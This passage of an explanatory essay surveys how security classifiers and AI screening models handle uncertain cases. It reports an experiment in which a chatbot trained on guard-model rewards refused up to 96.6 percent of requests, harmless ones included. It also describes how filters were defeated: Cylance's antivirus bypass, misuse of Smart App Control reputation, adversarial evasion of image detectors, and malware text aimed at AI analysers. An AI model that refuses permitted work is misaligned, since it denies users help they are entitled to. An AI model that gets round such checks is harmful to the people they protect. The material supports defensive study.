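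Microsoft blocked the eight authorities on 20 October. Six days later it announced it was also withdrawing default trust from seven certificates in the wider hierarchy, so some honest developers whose keys were sound may have problems too. Computers that were offline, or whose administrators had turned off automatic updates to the list of trusted certificates, needed a separate update. Stuxnet's main targets also included offline computers, so the last computers to receive an update blocking a bad certificate may be the ones an attacker most wants to reach.

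### Cylance and the trusted game

Cylance sold an antivirus product that relied heavily on a machine-learned score. On 18 July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could get malware past the product by adding text from a harmless program. The program was an online game, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). Cylance had apparently trained the product not to flag the game, perhaps because the game had caused too many false alarms.

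The added text changed only the evidence about the file, not what the malware did. In a simplified model, each group of features adds points to a file's score or subtracts them, and the total is the natural logarithm of the odds that the file is malicious. Suppose a piece of malware scores 6 for its suspicious code, which gives a probability of about 0.998. Adding text from the game, which scores −9, lowers the total to −3 and the probability to about 0.05. Cylance's real model was a neural network, which doesn't simply add up points, but one group of features could similarly outweigh nearly everything else.

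Skylight only had to find the bias already in the model. Unlike the academic researchers who poisoned SpamBayes in experiments, it didn't need to influence the training data.

Estimates of the method's success rate differ. Skylight claims, in a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database, that it worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 percent of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported rate as about 85 percent, but adds that Cylance's own tests found 50 percent. The center, which coordinates responses to security flaws, considered the attack easy at either rate.

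Cylance released a patch on 21 July and installed it on customers' computers automatically. The company described three changes:

- It added checks for signs that somebody had manipulated a file's features.
- It changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

In the simplified model, limiting the weight of the game's text to −3 would leave the malware with a score of 3, or a probability of about 0.95. However, the game itself, or another legitimate program that looks suspicious, may then cause false alarms again.

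Cylance said that it had fully fixed the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center disagreed, arguing that the features left in the model almost certainly gave attackers enough room to try again. It based this on successful attacks on neural networks that recognise faces or road scenes, but acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made such attacks harder. Skylight hadn't tested other companies' products, and Loeb thought they might be safer because they depended less on machine learning. The center likewise advised developers to keep using block lists and fixed rules alongside a learned score.

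Smart App Control also uses machine learning. According to Microsoft's *Application and driver control*, it draws on information that the company updates daily, so Microsoft can correct a bad prediction quickly once somebody notices it. Until then, a file wrongly predicted to be safe can run without a signature check, although Microsoft's separate antivirus program may still catch it. Some malware now also contains text addressed to the AI model that analyses it, which gives attackers a new way to influence the model's verdict.

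### Reputation borrowed, grown and kept

Elastic's researchers found three ways to get a hostile file past Smart App Control by misusing a good reputation.

Attackers could borrow a good reputation by running a hostile script through an interpreter, a trusted program that carries out instructions from another file. The interpreter deserves its reputation, but the script benefits from it too. Air controllers can make a similar mistake when they extend one aircraft's friendly label to others flying beside it.

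An attacker could also get a good label for a new program. The researchers made one that appeared harmless but would be useful to an attacker later. It received a good label about two hours after they ran it on one machine. The program earned trust without being widely used, but a single trial is weak evidence of how often the method would work. SmartScreen seemed to require more use before it trusted a file.

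The third way was to alter a trusted file without losing its reputation. The researchers changed parts of the code in such a file and added some of their own. The altered file had a hash that Microsoft had never seen, yet Smart App Control let it run. Elastic could only guess why. The service may also rate files by how closely they resemble known good ones.

Elastic called these design weaknesses, and Microsoft could not correct any of them with a single patch. Blocking individual interpreters helps only until attackers find others, and interpreters also have legitimate uses. Elastic recommended watching what programs do after they start. This advice suits its business, since it sells software that does this, but behaviour is the one kind of evidence that a borrowed reputation doesn't change. Elastic still considered reputation a powerful defence against common malware.

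Elastic's researchers also found an ordinary bug in how Windows handles certain shortcut files. When somebody downloads a file, the browser attaches a note recording that it came from the internet, and SmartScreen examines only files that have this note. Windows removed the note from these shortcut files before the security check. Elastic reported the bug to Microsoft and found samples exploiting it that were more than six years old.

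@IT's *26H2初の月例更新で何が変わる？* (2026) reports that the Windows updates of 13 October 2026 fixed another flaw that attackers were already using to get round this protection. The victim still had to open the file, but might see no warning. In both cases, the attacker removed the reason for checking the file without adding anything that made it look friendly.

### McAfee and a core Windows file

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a faulty update to its list of virus patterns. The update was meant to catch a virus called Wecorl, but on computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3 it also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) confirms that the file was genuine. McAfee's software quarantined or deleted it, and many computers crashed, restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

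The error occurred without anyone falsifying anything. According to Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010), McAfee told customers that its tests had not covered that version of Windows together with one of its main business products, and that it had recently changed its test environment. 404 Tech Support reports second-hand, from a talk by a McAfee engineer, that a colleague of the engineer had adapted the tests to one government customer's computers and nobody had changed them back.

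McAfee said that less than half of one percent of its business customers were affected. Dark Reading reports that 17,000 machines at a Swedish telephone company were among those affected. Several hospital emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients who didn't have traumatic injuries, according to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*.

The false label was hard to undo. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that McAfee's central management system had spread the update quickly through large organisations but couldn't send the correction to computers that had lost their network connection. Staff had to visit each one. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses of up to 300,000 affected machines and an estimate of 30 minutes' work on each. If both are right, the repairs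 took up to 150,000 hours.

Treating all files alike is dangerous because the attack threshold from the first section, 1 − d/F, depends on how much harm a wrong removal would do. If waiting does 1 unit of harm and wrongly removing a game does 10, the threshold is 0.9. If wrongly removing a core Windows file such as svchost.exe does 10,000, the threshold is 0.9999. A pattern match strong enough to justify deleting the game can be far too weak to justify deleting svchost.exe.

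McAfee withdrew the update, released a corrected one and offered to pay reasonable repair costs. It promised more testing and an allow list of critical system files, according to iTnews' *McAfee apologises for security update blunder*. Such a list has to identify files by hash, not just by name, because Wecorl attacked Windows system files and a list of names would protect an infected copy as well as a clean one.

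### A new fingerprint resets the label

Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash completely. A list of hashes then has no entry for the new version, and any reputation attached to the old hash does not carry over. The file becomes unknown, even though it may behave exactly as before. Anyone who alters a file can therefore reset its label, including a developer who only fixes a spelling mistake.

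The consequences depend on the default. The table assumes a system that identifies files only by exact hash and signature.

| File after a small change | Label before | Result if the system allows unknowns | Result if it blocks unsigned unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware, unsigned | Known bad | Runs | Blocked |
| Honest program, unsigned | Known good | Runs | Blocked |
| Honest program, signed again by its developer | Known good | Runs | Runs |
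| Known malware, newly signed with a stolen certificate | Known bad | Runs | Runs |

Under strict blocking, an attacker gains nothing by altering unsigned malware so that its label resets from known bad to unknown, because both classes are blocked. Under the permissive default, the antivirus company has to find and list each altered copy, while the attacker can produce more with almost no effort. Patterns and learned scores reduce the attacker's advantage because they can recognise a slightly altered file.

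In Elastic's third finding, Smart App Control made the opposite error and kept a good label on a file that somebody had altered. Loose matching lets legitimate programs keep their reputation through small updates, but it may also let a trusted program keep its reputation after someone inserts hostile code. Exact matching prevents this, but legitimate unsigned programs then have to rebuild their reputation with each release.

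### What strict blocking costs honest developers

Suppose the food bank's volunteer releases an update every 14 days, and an unsigned file needs ten days to earn a good reputation. Her program will be unknown, and therefore blocked, for ten of every 14 days. With only a few dozen users, it may never earn a reputation. The usual solution is to sign the updates, so that reputation can attach to her certificate and carry over to the next version. But a certificate takes effort to obtain and usually costs money, which is a greater burden for someone who gives a program away than for a software company.

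Signing the main program doesn't always solve the problem. Grant_Shirreffs (2022), in *Smart App Control*, complained on a Microsoft forum that the feature had blocked components of Microsoft's own .NET software on a newly installed copy of Windows. He believed, but had not confirmed, that Microsoft had signed those files. Windows Report's *Windows 11 KB5074105 Removes Major Limitation From Smart App Control* describes a later case in which the feature blocked a utility from the computer maker ASUS and the only workaround was to turn the feature off entirely. These individual reports don't show how often Smart App Control blocks legitimate software. Microsoft's *Test your app with Smart App Control* describes how developers can check for problems beforehand by recording what the feature would block without blocking it.

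For years, users who turned the feature off could turn it back on only by reinstalling Windows. Someone who turned it off to run one wrongly blocked program could therefore lose its protection against everything else. Microsoft's *April 30, 2026—KB5083806 (OS Build 28000.1896) Preview* (2026) began to remove this restriction by letting users turn the feature on and off in the settings. In October, another update disabled the switch on some computers where the feature was off. Clubic's *Windows 11 : Microsoft corrige un bug particulièrement malvenu pour la sécurité* reports that Microsoft released a fix on 28 October for the two main current versions of Windows 11.

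In February 2026, Microsoft announced in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* that Windows would move towards running only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default. Users and administrators would be able to make exceptions for specific apps. That would help the food bank, whose staff could allow one label printer without loosening the rules for other programs. But attackers could try to persuade users to make exceptions for malware. And if unsigned malware stops working on most computers, stolen and fraudulently bought certificates will become more valuable.

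A signature can also stop being accepted when the rules for checking it change. @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026) reports that Windows updates in November 2026 introduced stricter checks on signed scripts for PowerShell, a tool that administrators use to automate their work. Some scripts with faulty text encoding passed the old check but may fail the new one, even though nobody has edited them. Their owners have to save them with the correct encoding and sign them again.

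Microsoft is now applying a similar judgement to whole computers. Mynavi News' *Windows 11に新セキュリティ機能、設定によってはアプリが起動できなくなる可能性* (2026) describes Windows Baseline Protection, which checks whether eight existing security features are active and reports the result to any app that requests it. The app's developer decides whether to ignore a failure, show a warning or refuse to start. Microsoft plans a general release in 2027. In 2022, Microsoft told gamers they could turn off one of the eight features, memory integrity, to improve performance. Those who did so will fail the check until they turn it back on.

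## Image recognisers that can answer "unknown"

Unlike Smart App Control, an ordinary image recogniser has no "unknown" label. It is usually a neural network, a program that learns to name objects from many labelled pictures. If its designers trained it only on airliners, fighters and helicopters, it will label a weather balloon as one of those. Designers can add an "unknown" label, but an attacker may then alter an image to make the recogniser give an unfamiliar object a familiar label or label a familiar object "unknown".

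### How a balloon becomes a helicopter

For each class j, the network calculates a score, v_j. A formula called softmax then turns the scores for all N classes into probabilities:

P(j) = e^(v_j) / (e^(v_1) + e^(v_2) + … + e^(v_N))

These probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "none of the above". The simplest remedy is a confidence threshold, as in Chow's rule: the system answers "unknown" if the highest probability is below, say, 0.9. This works only if unfamiliar objects get low probabilities, and often they don't, as these invented scores illustrate:

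| Object | Helicopter score | Fighter score | Airliner score | Probability of "helicopter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical helicopter | 12 | 8 | 7 | 0.98 |
| Weather balloon | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |

The balloon scores much lower in every class, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Those differences are the same in both rows, so both objects pass the threshold and are labelled helicopters.

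*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) describes how a network trained on 1,000 kinds of object labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" and an unfamiliar fish "hammerhead shark". Other researchers had created "fooling images", which are meaningless to people but which networks label with near certainty. Bendale and Boult concluded that only a small fraction of unfamiliar images get low probabilities in every class.

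### Distance from known examples

Their own method, OpenMax, also checks whether the whole set of scores resembles those of known examples. It works roughly like this:

1. For each class, average the scores of the training images that the network labelled correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images is from the average, and fit a statistical curve to the largest distances.
3. Measure how far a new image is from the average for its leading class. The curve converts this distance into w, the estimated probability that the image doesn't belong there.
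4. Move the share w of the leading class's score to a new class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the classes, including "unknown".

The full version adjusts several leading classes. The system answers "unknown" if that class wins or if the winner's probability is too low.

The balloon is far from the average helicopter, so suppose w is 0.9. Its helicopter score falls from 5 to 0.5 and the other 4.5 goes to "unknown", which gives "unknown" a probability of 0.94. With a w of 0.02, the real helicopter still has a probability of 0.97 for "helicopter".

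OpenMax can still mistake an unfamiliar object for a known one that it resembles. A large drone with rotors might score 11.5, 8 and 7, close to the average scores for a helicopter. If w is 0.03, OpenMax labels the drone "helicopter" with a probability of 0.94. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that their method may not reject an unfamiliar kind of shark if the network already knows other sharks.

OpenMax was tested on 50,000 pictures of known classes, 15,000 of unfamiliar objects and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the plain network. The plain network gets all 30,000 unfamiliar and fooling images wrong because it cannot answer "unknown", and OpenMax's net gain over it equals about a third of that number.

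Designers can also add a separate detector. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, trained a second network to redraw each image as an example of the class the recogniser had chosen. If somebody has altered a photograph of a cat so that the recogniser labels it "dog", the redrawn picture looks more like a dog, so it differs noticeably from the photograph. The detector flags an image when this difference is unusually large by the standard of ordinary training images.

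### Attackers who know about the detector

The altered cat photograph is an adversarial example, an image changed slightly, often invisibly, to make a network mislabel it. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which small changes will raise the score of the wrong class. If he also has the detector, he can look for changes that fool both.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers. Six were significantly less effective than people had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector defeated all ten.

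One of the detectors was a network with an extra class for altered images. It caught 98.5 percent of altered handwritten digits from an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes about 10 percent larger on average.

Another detector measured how close an image was to known examples, much as OpenMax does. On small colour photographs, the altered version looked more typical than the original in 80 percent of cases, so the detector was useless there.

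The detector that was hardest to fool ran the network 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and checked whether the answer changed. It caught 95 percent of altered photographs when the attacker didn't know about it. The first attack Carlini and Wagner designed against it failed, because the detector still caught 60 percent of the images. They then searched for changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and 98 percent of the resulting images got past the detector. On the photographs, the changes had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

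OpenMax has similar trouble with altered images. Bendale and Boult expected it to reject one if the true and false classes were very different, such as a shark labelled "scuba diver", but not if one kind of shark was labelled as another. They left such images out of their main test because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), a survey, reports that OpenMax handles fooling images but fails on adversarial ones.

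### What the "unknown" label can gain

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands changes to an image up to some size can be used to build a recogniser that withstands changes half as large without ever answering "unknown". Detecting an altered image and labelling it correctly are therefore closely linked, though many researchers had assumed that detection was easier.

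Suppose a detector is reliable for changes of up to 8 units. Whatever an attacker does within that limit, it gives either the right label or "unknown". Now take an image that somebody has changed by 4 units or less:

1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it answers "unknown", search every possible image within 4 units of the altered one until the detector gives a label, and use that.

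The search always finds something, because the original image is within 4 units and the detector labels it correctly. Anything else it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 units from the original, and any label the detector gives within that distance is also correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof is useful for testing claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. One supposedly handled 75 percent of small colour photographs correctly against changes of size 2.9. If so, it could be turned into a recogniser that was right 75 percent of the time against changes of size 1.45, where the best known recogniser was right 30 percent of the time. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a recogniser far better than any that existed.

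This does not prove that the twelve claims were false, because a recogniser with unlimited computing time might be that much better than a practical one. But Tramèr knew of no way to turn extra computing into such robustness, and the evidence suggested that recognisers lacked training data rather than computing time. Most of the inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke a number of the detectors.

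### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers often measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar or altered image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50 percent.

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, compared 16 detectors on four recognisers trained on everyday photographs. They used ten attacks that tried to fool the recogniser but made no attempt to evade the detector. Averaged over the attacks, the AUROCs ranged from 47 to 72 percent. Their own detector, TriScore, did best on all four recognisers, with 62 to 72 percent. It combines three signs of trouble:

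- The recogniser's scores are unusual overall.
- A small change would be enough to alter the label.
- The prediction changes when the picture is mirrored or slightly cropped.

Even TriScore would be hard to use as a defence. To catch 95 percent of the altered images, it would have to flag between 71 and 89 percent of the ordinary ones, depending on the recogniser. If 1,000 ordinary images and 10 altered ones arrived, staff using the best of the four recognisers would still have to check more than 700 ordinary images to find nine or ten altered ones. Gursoy and Mansard also state that TriScore is not robust against an attacker who targets it.

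Good results on unfamiliar objects did not reliably predict good results under attack. Three detectors that rely on features of the training images scored 26 to 28 points lower on average on altered images than on unfamiliar objects, while TriScore scored about 17 points lower.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested attacks that make an unfamiliar image look familiar, which may produce a false friend, and attacks that make a familiar image look unfamiliar, which produces a forced unknown. Their defence, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and takes the median of their familiarity scores. It also checks how widely the scores vary, because they tend to vary more for unfamiliar images.

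The table gives AUROCs for small colour photographs, with and without the defence. The first column gives the largest change the attacker could make to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Largest change | Unfamiliar made familiar: confidence alone | Same attack, with ROSS | Familiar made unfamiliar: confidence alone | Same attack, with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 78% | 68% | 78% |
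| 4 | 25% | 70% | 49% | 70% |
| 8 | 4% | 53% | 28% | 52% |

At an AUROC of 4 percent, the detector ranks nearly every pair of images the wrong way round. Reversing its verdicts wouldn't help, since it would then be wrong about unaltered images. With ROSS, the detector does little better than guessing under the strongest attack, but that is still a large improvement. Some earlier defences worked against attacks in only one direction. One kept an AUROC of 56 percent when the attacker made familiar images look unfamiliar, but fell to 11 percent when the attacker made unfamiliar images look familiar.

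In these comparisons, the attacker targeted the underlying confidence score, not the complete defence. An attack designed for ROSS could do more damage, just as Carlini and Wagner's second attempt on the randomised detector succeeded by allowing for the randomness.

Keeping the detector secret gives little protection either. *RAID* (2025) studied a related task, recognising AI-generated images. It altered images to fool a group of detectors, then tested them on a detector outside the group. The outside detectors' AUROCs fell to between 2 and 36 percent. The attack succeeded 20 to 81 percent of the time against newer detectors that were not used to make the altered images.

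A poor result under attack is more informative than a good one, because a failed attack may just have been weak. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many robustness tests used mismatched models, unverified attack software or uneven amounts of computing. Averages can also mislead, because a real attacker would choose whichever attack worked best. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the average over five attacks and one condition without any attack, which is still broader than testing a single attack.

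### An operator who wants the system to be unsure

Outsiders can make a system answer "unknown" by altering images or poisoning its training data. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat from the system's operator. In its hypothetical example, a lender wants to avoid a group of applicants. Refusing them openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender's system labels them "uncertain" and sends them to a slow review with extra demands. Many applicants give up, and the records show few refusals.

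The researchers built such a system to show that it was possible. Their method, Mirage, retrains a network so that, for the chosen group, the right answer stays in first place but only by a small margin. With C possible answers, the training aims for this confidence in the right one:

ε + (1 − ε)/C

The operator chooses the margin, ε. For a yes-or-no question with ε = 0.2, the target is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong one. If the lender reviews every case with confidence below 0.8, almost the whole group ends up in review, even though the network still correctly predicts who will repay.

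Rabanser and colleagues tried this on tables of personal data as well as on images:

| Prediction | Group made "uncertain" | Accuracy for the group, before and after | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan | 93.6%, 93.7% | 11 points |
| High or low income | Married people in professional jobs | 76.3%, 76.3% | 9 points |
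| Age from a photograph | White men | 61.7%, 61.8% | 33 points |
| Type of object in a photograph | Willow trees | 92.0%, 92.2% | 58 points |

An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss the manipulation, but it shows in the last column. A network that hasn't been manipulated should be right in about 60 percent of the cases where it is 60 percent confident. If a network is right much more often than that, its confidence is too low.

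The gap for loans is smaller than one might expect because the manipulated cases are averaged with doubtful ones that have similar confidence. Suppose the network gives 100 honest cases and 50 manipulated ones a confidence of 60 percent. If it is right on 60 percent of the honest cases and 94 percent of the manipulated ones, its overall accuracy is about 71 percent, only 11 points above its confidence.

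### Checking the confidence of a secret model

A lender may refuse to show an auditor its model, and an auditor cannot trust figures that the lender calculated alone. Rabanser and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Their check, called Confidential Guardian, works like this:

1. The lender commits to a model, in encoded form, so that it cannot swap in another one during the audit.
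2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers.
3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that each result really came from that model.
4. The lender groups the cases by confidence and proves how far confidence and accuracy differ in each group.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed limit.

The auditor needs the comparison with accuracy as well as the proof in step 3. Rabanser and colleagues show that anyone can modify a network so that its confidence changes only in a chosen region. Running the modified network correctly would still produce the false uncertainty.

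The check can miss manipulation if the reference cases include too few people from the targeted group. An auditor who doesn't know which group that is needs a broad collection, preferably one that the lender hasn't seen. The lender can also make the gap smaller and harder to detect by choosing a larger ε, but a larger ε makes it harder to separate the targeted group from everyone else.

Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, not as proof of dishonesty. Networks can be underconfident by accident, and the method cannot identify the cause of a gap.

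Time and data transfer are another obstacle for images. A proof for one loan case took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication. For one face, the estimate was 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes. At those rates, proofs for 1,000 faces would take almost four days, compared with seven minutes for 1,000 loan cases.

The check also covers only the confidence figures. A lender with an honest model could still set a stricter threshold for some applicants or slow down their reviews. To detect that, an auditor would need to see what happened to people after the system labelled them "uncertain".

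### Tyres on bombers

Russian crews have laid car tyres on bombers parked in the open. A US official said the tyres could confuse image matching, in which a missile or drone compares its camera's view with stored pictures of targets. This is a possible effect rather than a measured one. The crews' purpose can't be inferred from the tyres alone, because tyres might also absorb some of the blast from a small drone.

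The idea is plausible because extra objects can confuse a recogniser. Bendale and Boult describe a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, that also contained a jeep. OpenMax rejected "agama", and the highest-scoring class was "jeep", with a probability of only 0.26. When they cropped the photograph, the system recognised the lizard in one part and the jeep in another. A weapon that examined parts of a bomber separately might likewise recognise an uncovered tail or engine. But this is one photograph and an old network, so it doesn't show how often tyres would work.

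The experiments with altered images don't settle the question either, because their attackers could change every pixel slightly, whereas tyres completely change part of the picture and have to work from different angles and in different light. Tramèr notes that his proof doesn't extend to visible patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the rule that lets the two distances of 4 units add up to at most 8.

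For a convincing test, testers would photograph the same aircraft with and without tyres, from the heights and angles at which a weapon approaches, and compare how often the weapon's own software recognised it. They should then add pictures of tyre-covered bombers to the stored set and repeat the test, because an opponent who has seen the tyres can add such pictures too.

Decoys, such as dummy aircraft, are meant to make a weapon recognise a false target, whereas tyres are meant to stop it from recognising a real one. A decoy that works is a false foe for the attacker, who wastes a weapon on it.

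Decoys and tyre-covered bombers make it harder to choose a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone's software gives an uncovered bomber a match of 0.95, a decoy 0.80 and a tyre-covered bomber 0.70. If the drone attacks only above 0.90, it ignores both the decoy and the covered bomber. If its operators lower the threshold to 0.65 to include the covered bomber, it attacks the decoy as well. No single threshold separates the two real bombers from the decoy, so the operators need other evidence, such as heat from engines that have recently run.

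The result also depends on what the weapon does by default when it is unsure. A drone that can circle may treat a doubtful match as unknown and look again from another side. A missile in its last seconds cannot wait, so its designers must decide beforehand whether it attacks the best match or a point on the map. If it flies to the coordinates of a parked bomber without comparing pictures, the tyres cannot confuse it, but it will miss a bomber that has moved.

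## Language models that screen requests and files

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies that offer chatbots built on such models often run a second model, called a guard model, to label users' requests and the chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. Unlike the weather balloon in the previous section, a request may have no single correct label. A question about how burglars open locks could be fine on a locksmiths' forum but unwelcome in an app for children.

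Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), it covers text whose harmfulness depends on the context, or that different applications may judge differently. Two operators who know everything about a controversial message may still label it differently, whereas more evidence may settle what an unknown aircraft is.

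### How the middle label came about

Few of the training examples clearly belonged in the middle, so the developers had to find more. They had noticed that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a model more permissive, so that it moved some borderline messages from unsafe to safe. They used this effect as follows:

1. Split the training data into halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on A with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one becomes strict and the other loose.
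3. Use both models to label B. Where they disagree, label the message controversial.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.
5. Split the data again and correct remaining errors in each half with models trained on the other, using a larger model as a teacher.

Training on one half and labelling the other matters because a model may simply reproduce labels it has already learned.

Suppose the strict model labels a message unsafe above a 30 percent chance of harm, and the loose one only above 70 percent. The models disagree about a message at 50 percent, so it is labelled controversial. They work like the two thresholds in the first section, except that the mix of training examples, rather than the consequences of errors and waiting, determines the undecided band.

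The technical report describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples, which contradicts the developers' finding that such examples make a model permissive. They may have swapped the two descriptions. That would not affect the final labels, because they depend only on whether the two models disagree.

A more serious limitation is that the models are closely related. Earlier Qwen models voted on many of the original labels, and the strict and loose models learned from the same data. If both have the same blind spot, they will agree on a wrong label and the message will not be placed in the middle category.

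### Strict and loose settings

An operator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial messages as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts them as safe. Zhao and colleagues compare the modes by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages that the model flags. It equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of harmful messages.

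In an invented example, the model labels 20 messages unsafe and 10 controversial, and everything it labels safe is harmless. Under one test set's permissive rules, all 20 unsafe messages and 2 of the controversial ones are harmful. Strict mode then scores 2 × 22/(30 + 22), or 85 percent, and loose mode scores 2 × 20/(20 + 22), or 95 percent. Under stricter rules, 8 of the controversial messages are harmful, so strict mode scores 97 percent and loose mode 83 percent. The better mode depends on the rules, even though the model's labels are the same.

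The largest version of Qwen3Guard shows this pattern on seven sets of English requests:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Qwen3Guard's published average is 90.0 because the developers took the better mode for each test set. An operator who kept to one mode would get about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, the best competing model. On chatbots' answers, Qwen3Guard leads in either mode, averaging 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, against 79.9 for the best competitor.

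The developers also trained a medium-sized version without the middle label. It averaged 85.8 on the same requests, compared with 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode for the version with three labels. The third label therefore doesn't make the model more accurate in general, though it helps an operator who already knows how strict their rules are.

Loose mode is riskier in some languages than in others. On a multilingual test of harmful requests, switching from strict to loose lowered the score from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, but from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. The model evidently puts many more harmful requests in the middle category in Arabic than in English. An operator who tests loose mode only in English may not realise how much it lets through in Arabic.

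Neither mode holds a controversial message for a person to review, as a mail filter can. Operators could build a review queue, but users often treat "controversial" as one of the other labels. For example, *PGuard* (2026), which compares a newer guard model with older ones, tests Qwen3Guard only in strict mode.

In one experiment, the Qwen team trained a chatbot by rewarding it only when Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe. When the chatbot answered without step-by-step reasoning, this training raised its refusal rate from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. The test set contained 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, so if the rate covers all of them, the chatbot refused at least 135 harmless requests. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3 percent. An independent guard model rated 98.1 percent of the answers from this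 second version safe, but a larger language model rated only 86.5 percent safe.

### Friends by proven identity

Requests for help with hacking are especially hard to judge from the text alone, because a bank's security tester and a thief may ask for an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) in the same words. Some AI developers refuse such requests by default and give wider access to people who prove they do defensive work.

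OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters that screen requests to the company's general models. Daybreak Red also gives access to models with special training in security work. OpenAI measured how often each arrangement completed advanced requests, such as ones to bypass a login or combine several flaws into one attack:

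| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made little difference here because the general model itself refused nearly all of these requests. OpenAI had to train a different model before verified users got what they asked for. The test covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with routine defence. It also doesn't measure how many attackers pass the identity check.

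Applicants must verify their identity, make legal declarations and accept monitoring. Since 1 September 2026, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account harder to take over. The label "friend" now applies to the account and, as with IFF replies and signed programs, does not prove good intentions.

OpenAI set stricter default limits on GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls "Critical". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general version can review and repair code but refuses to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work at first, with Daybreak Blue to follow.

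The company also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk. In effect, it sorts people into verified defenders, suspected attackers and everybody else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra refuses a broader range of requests from flagged users, but doesn't explain how an account gets flagged.

According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum, Anthropic and Google also restrict their most capable hacking tools to separate access levels.

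### Honest users without proof

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate work, and it expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt users' work more at launch than it ultimately intends. The safeguards may also interrupt long tasks that have no obvious connection to security. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops if a customer's own software is calling the model directly.

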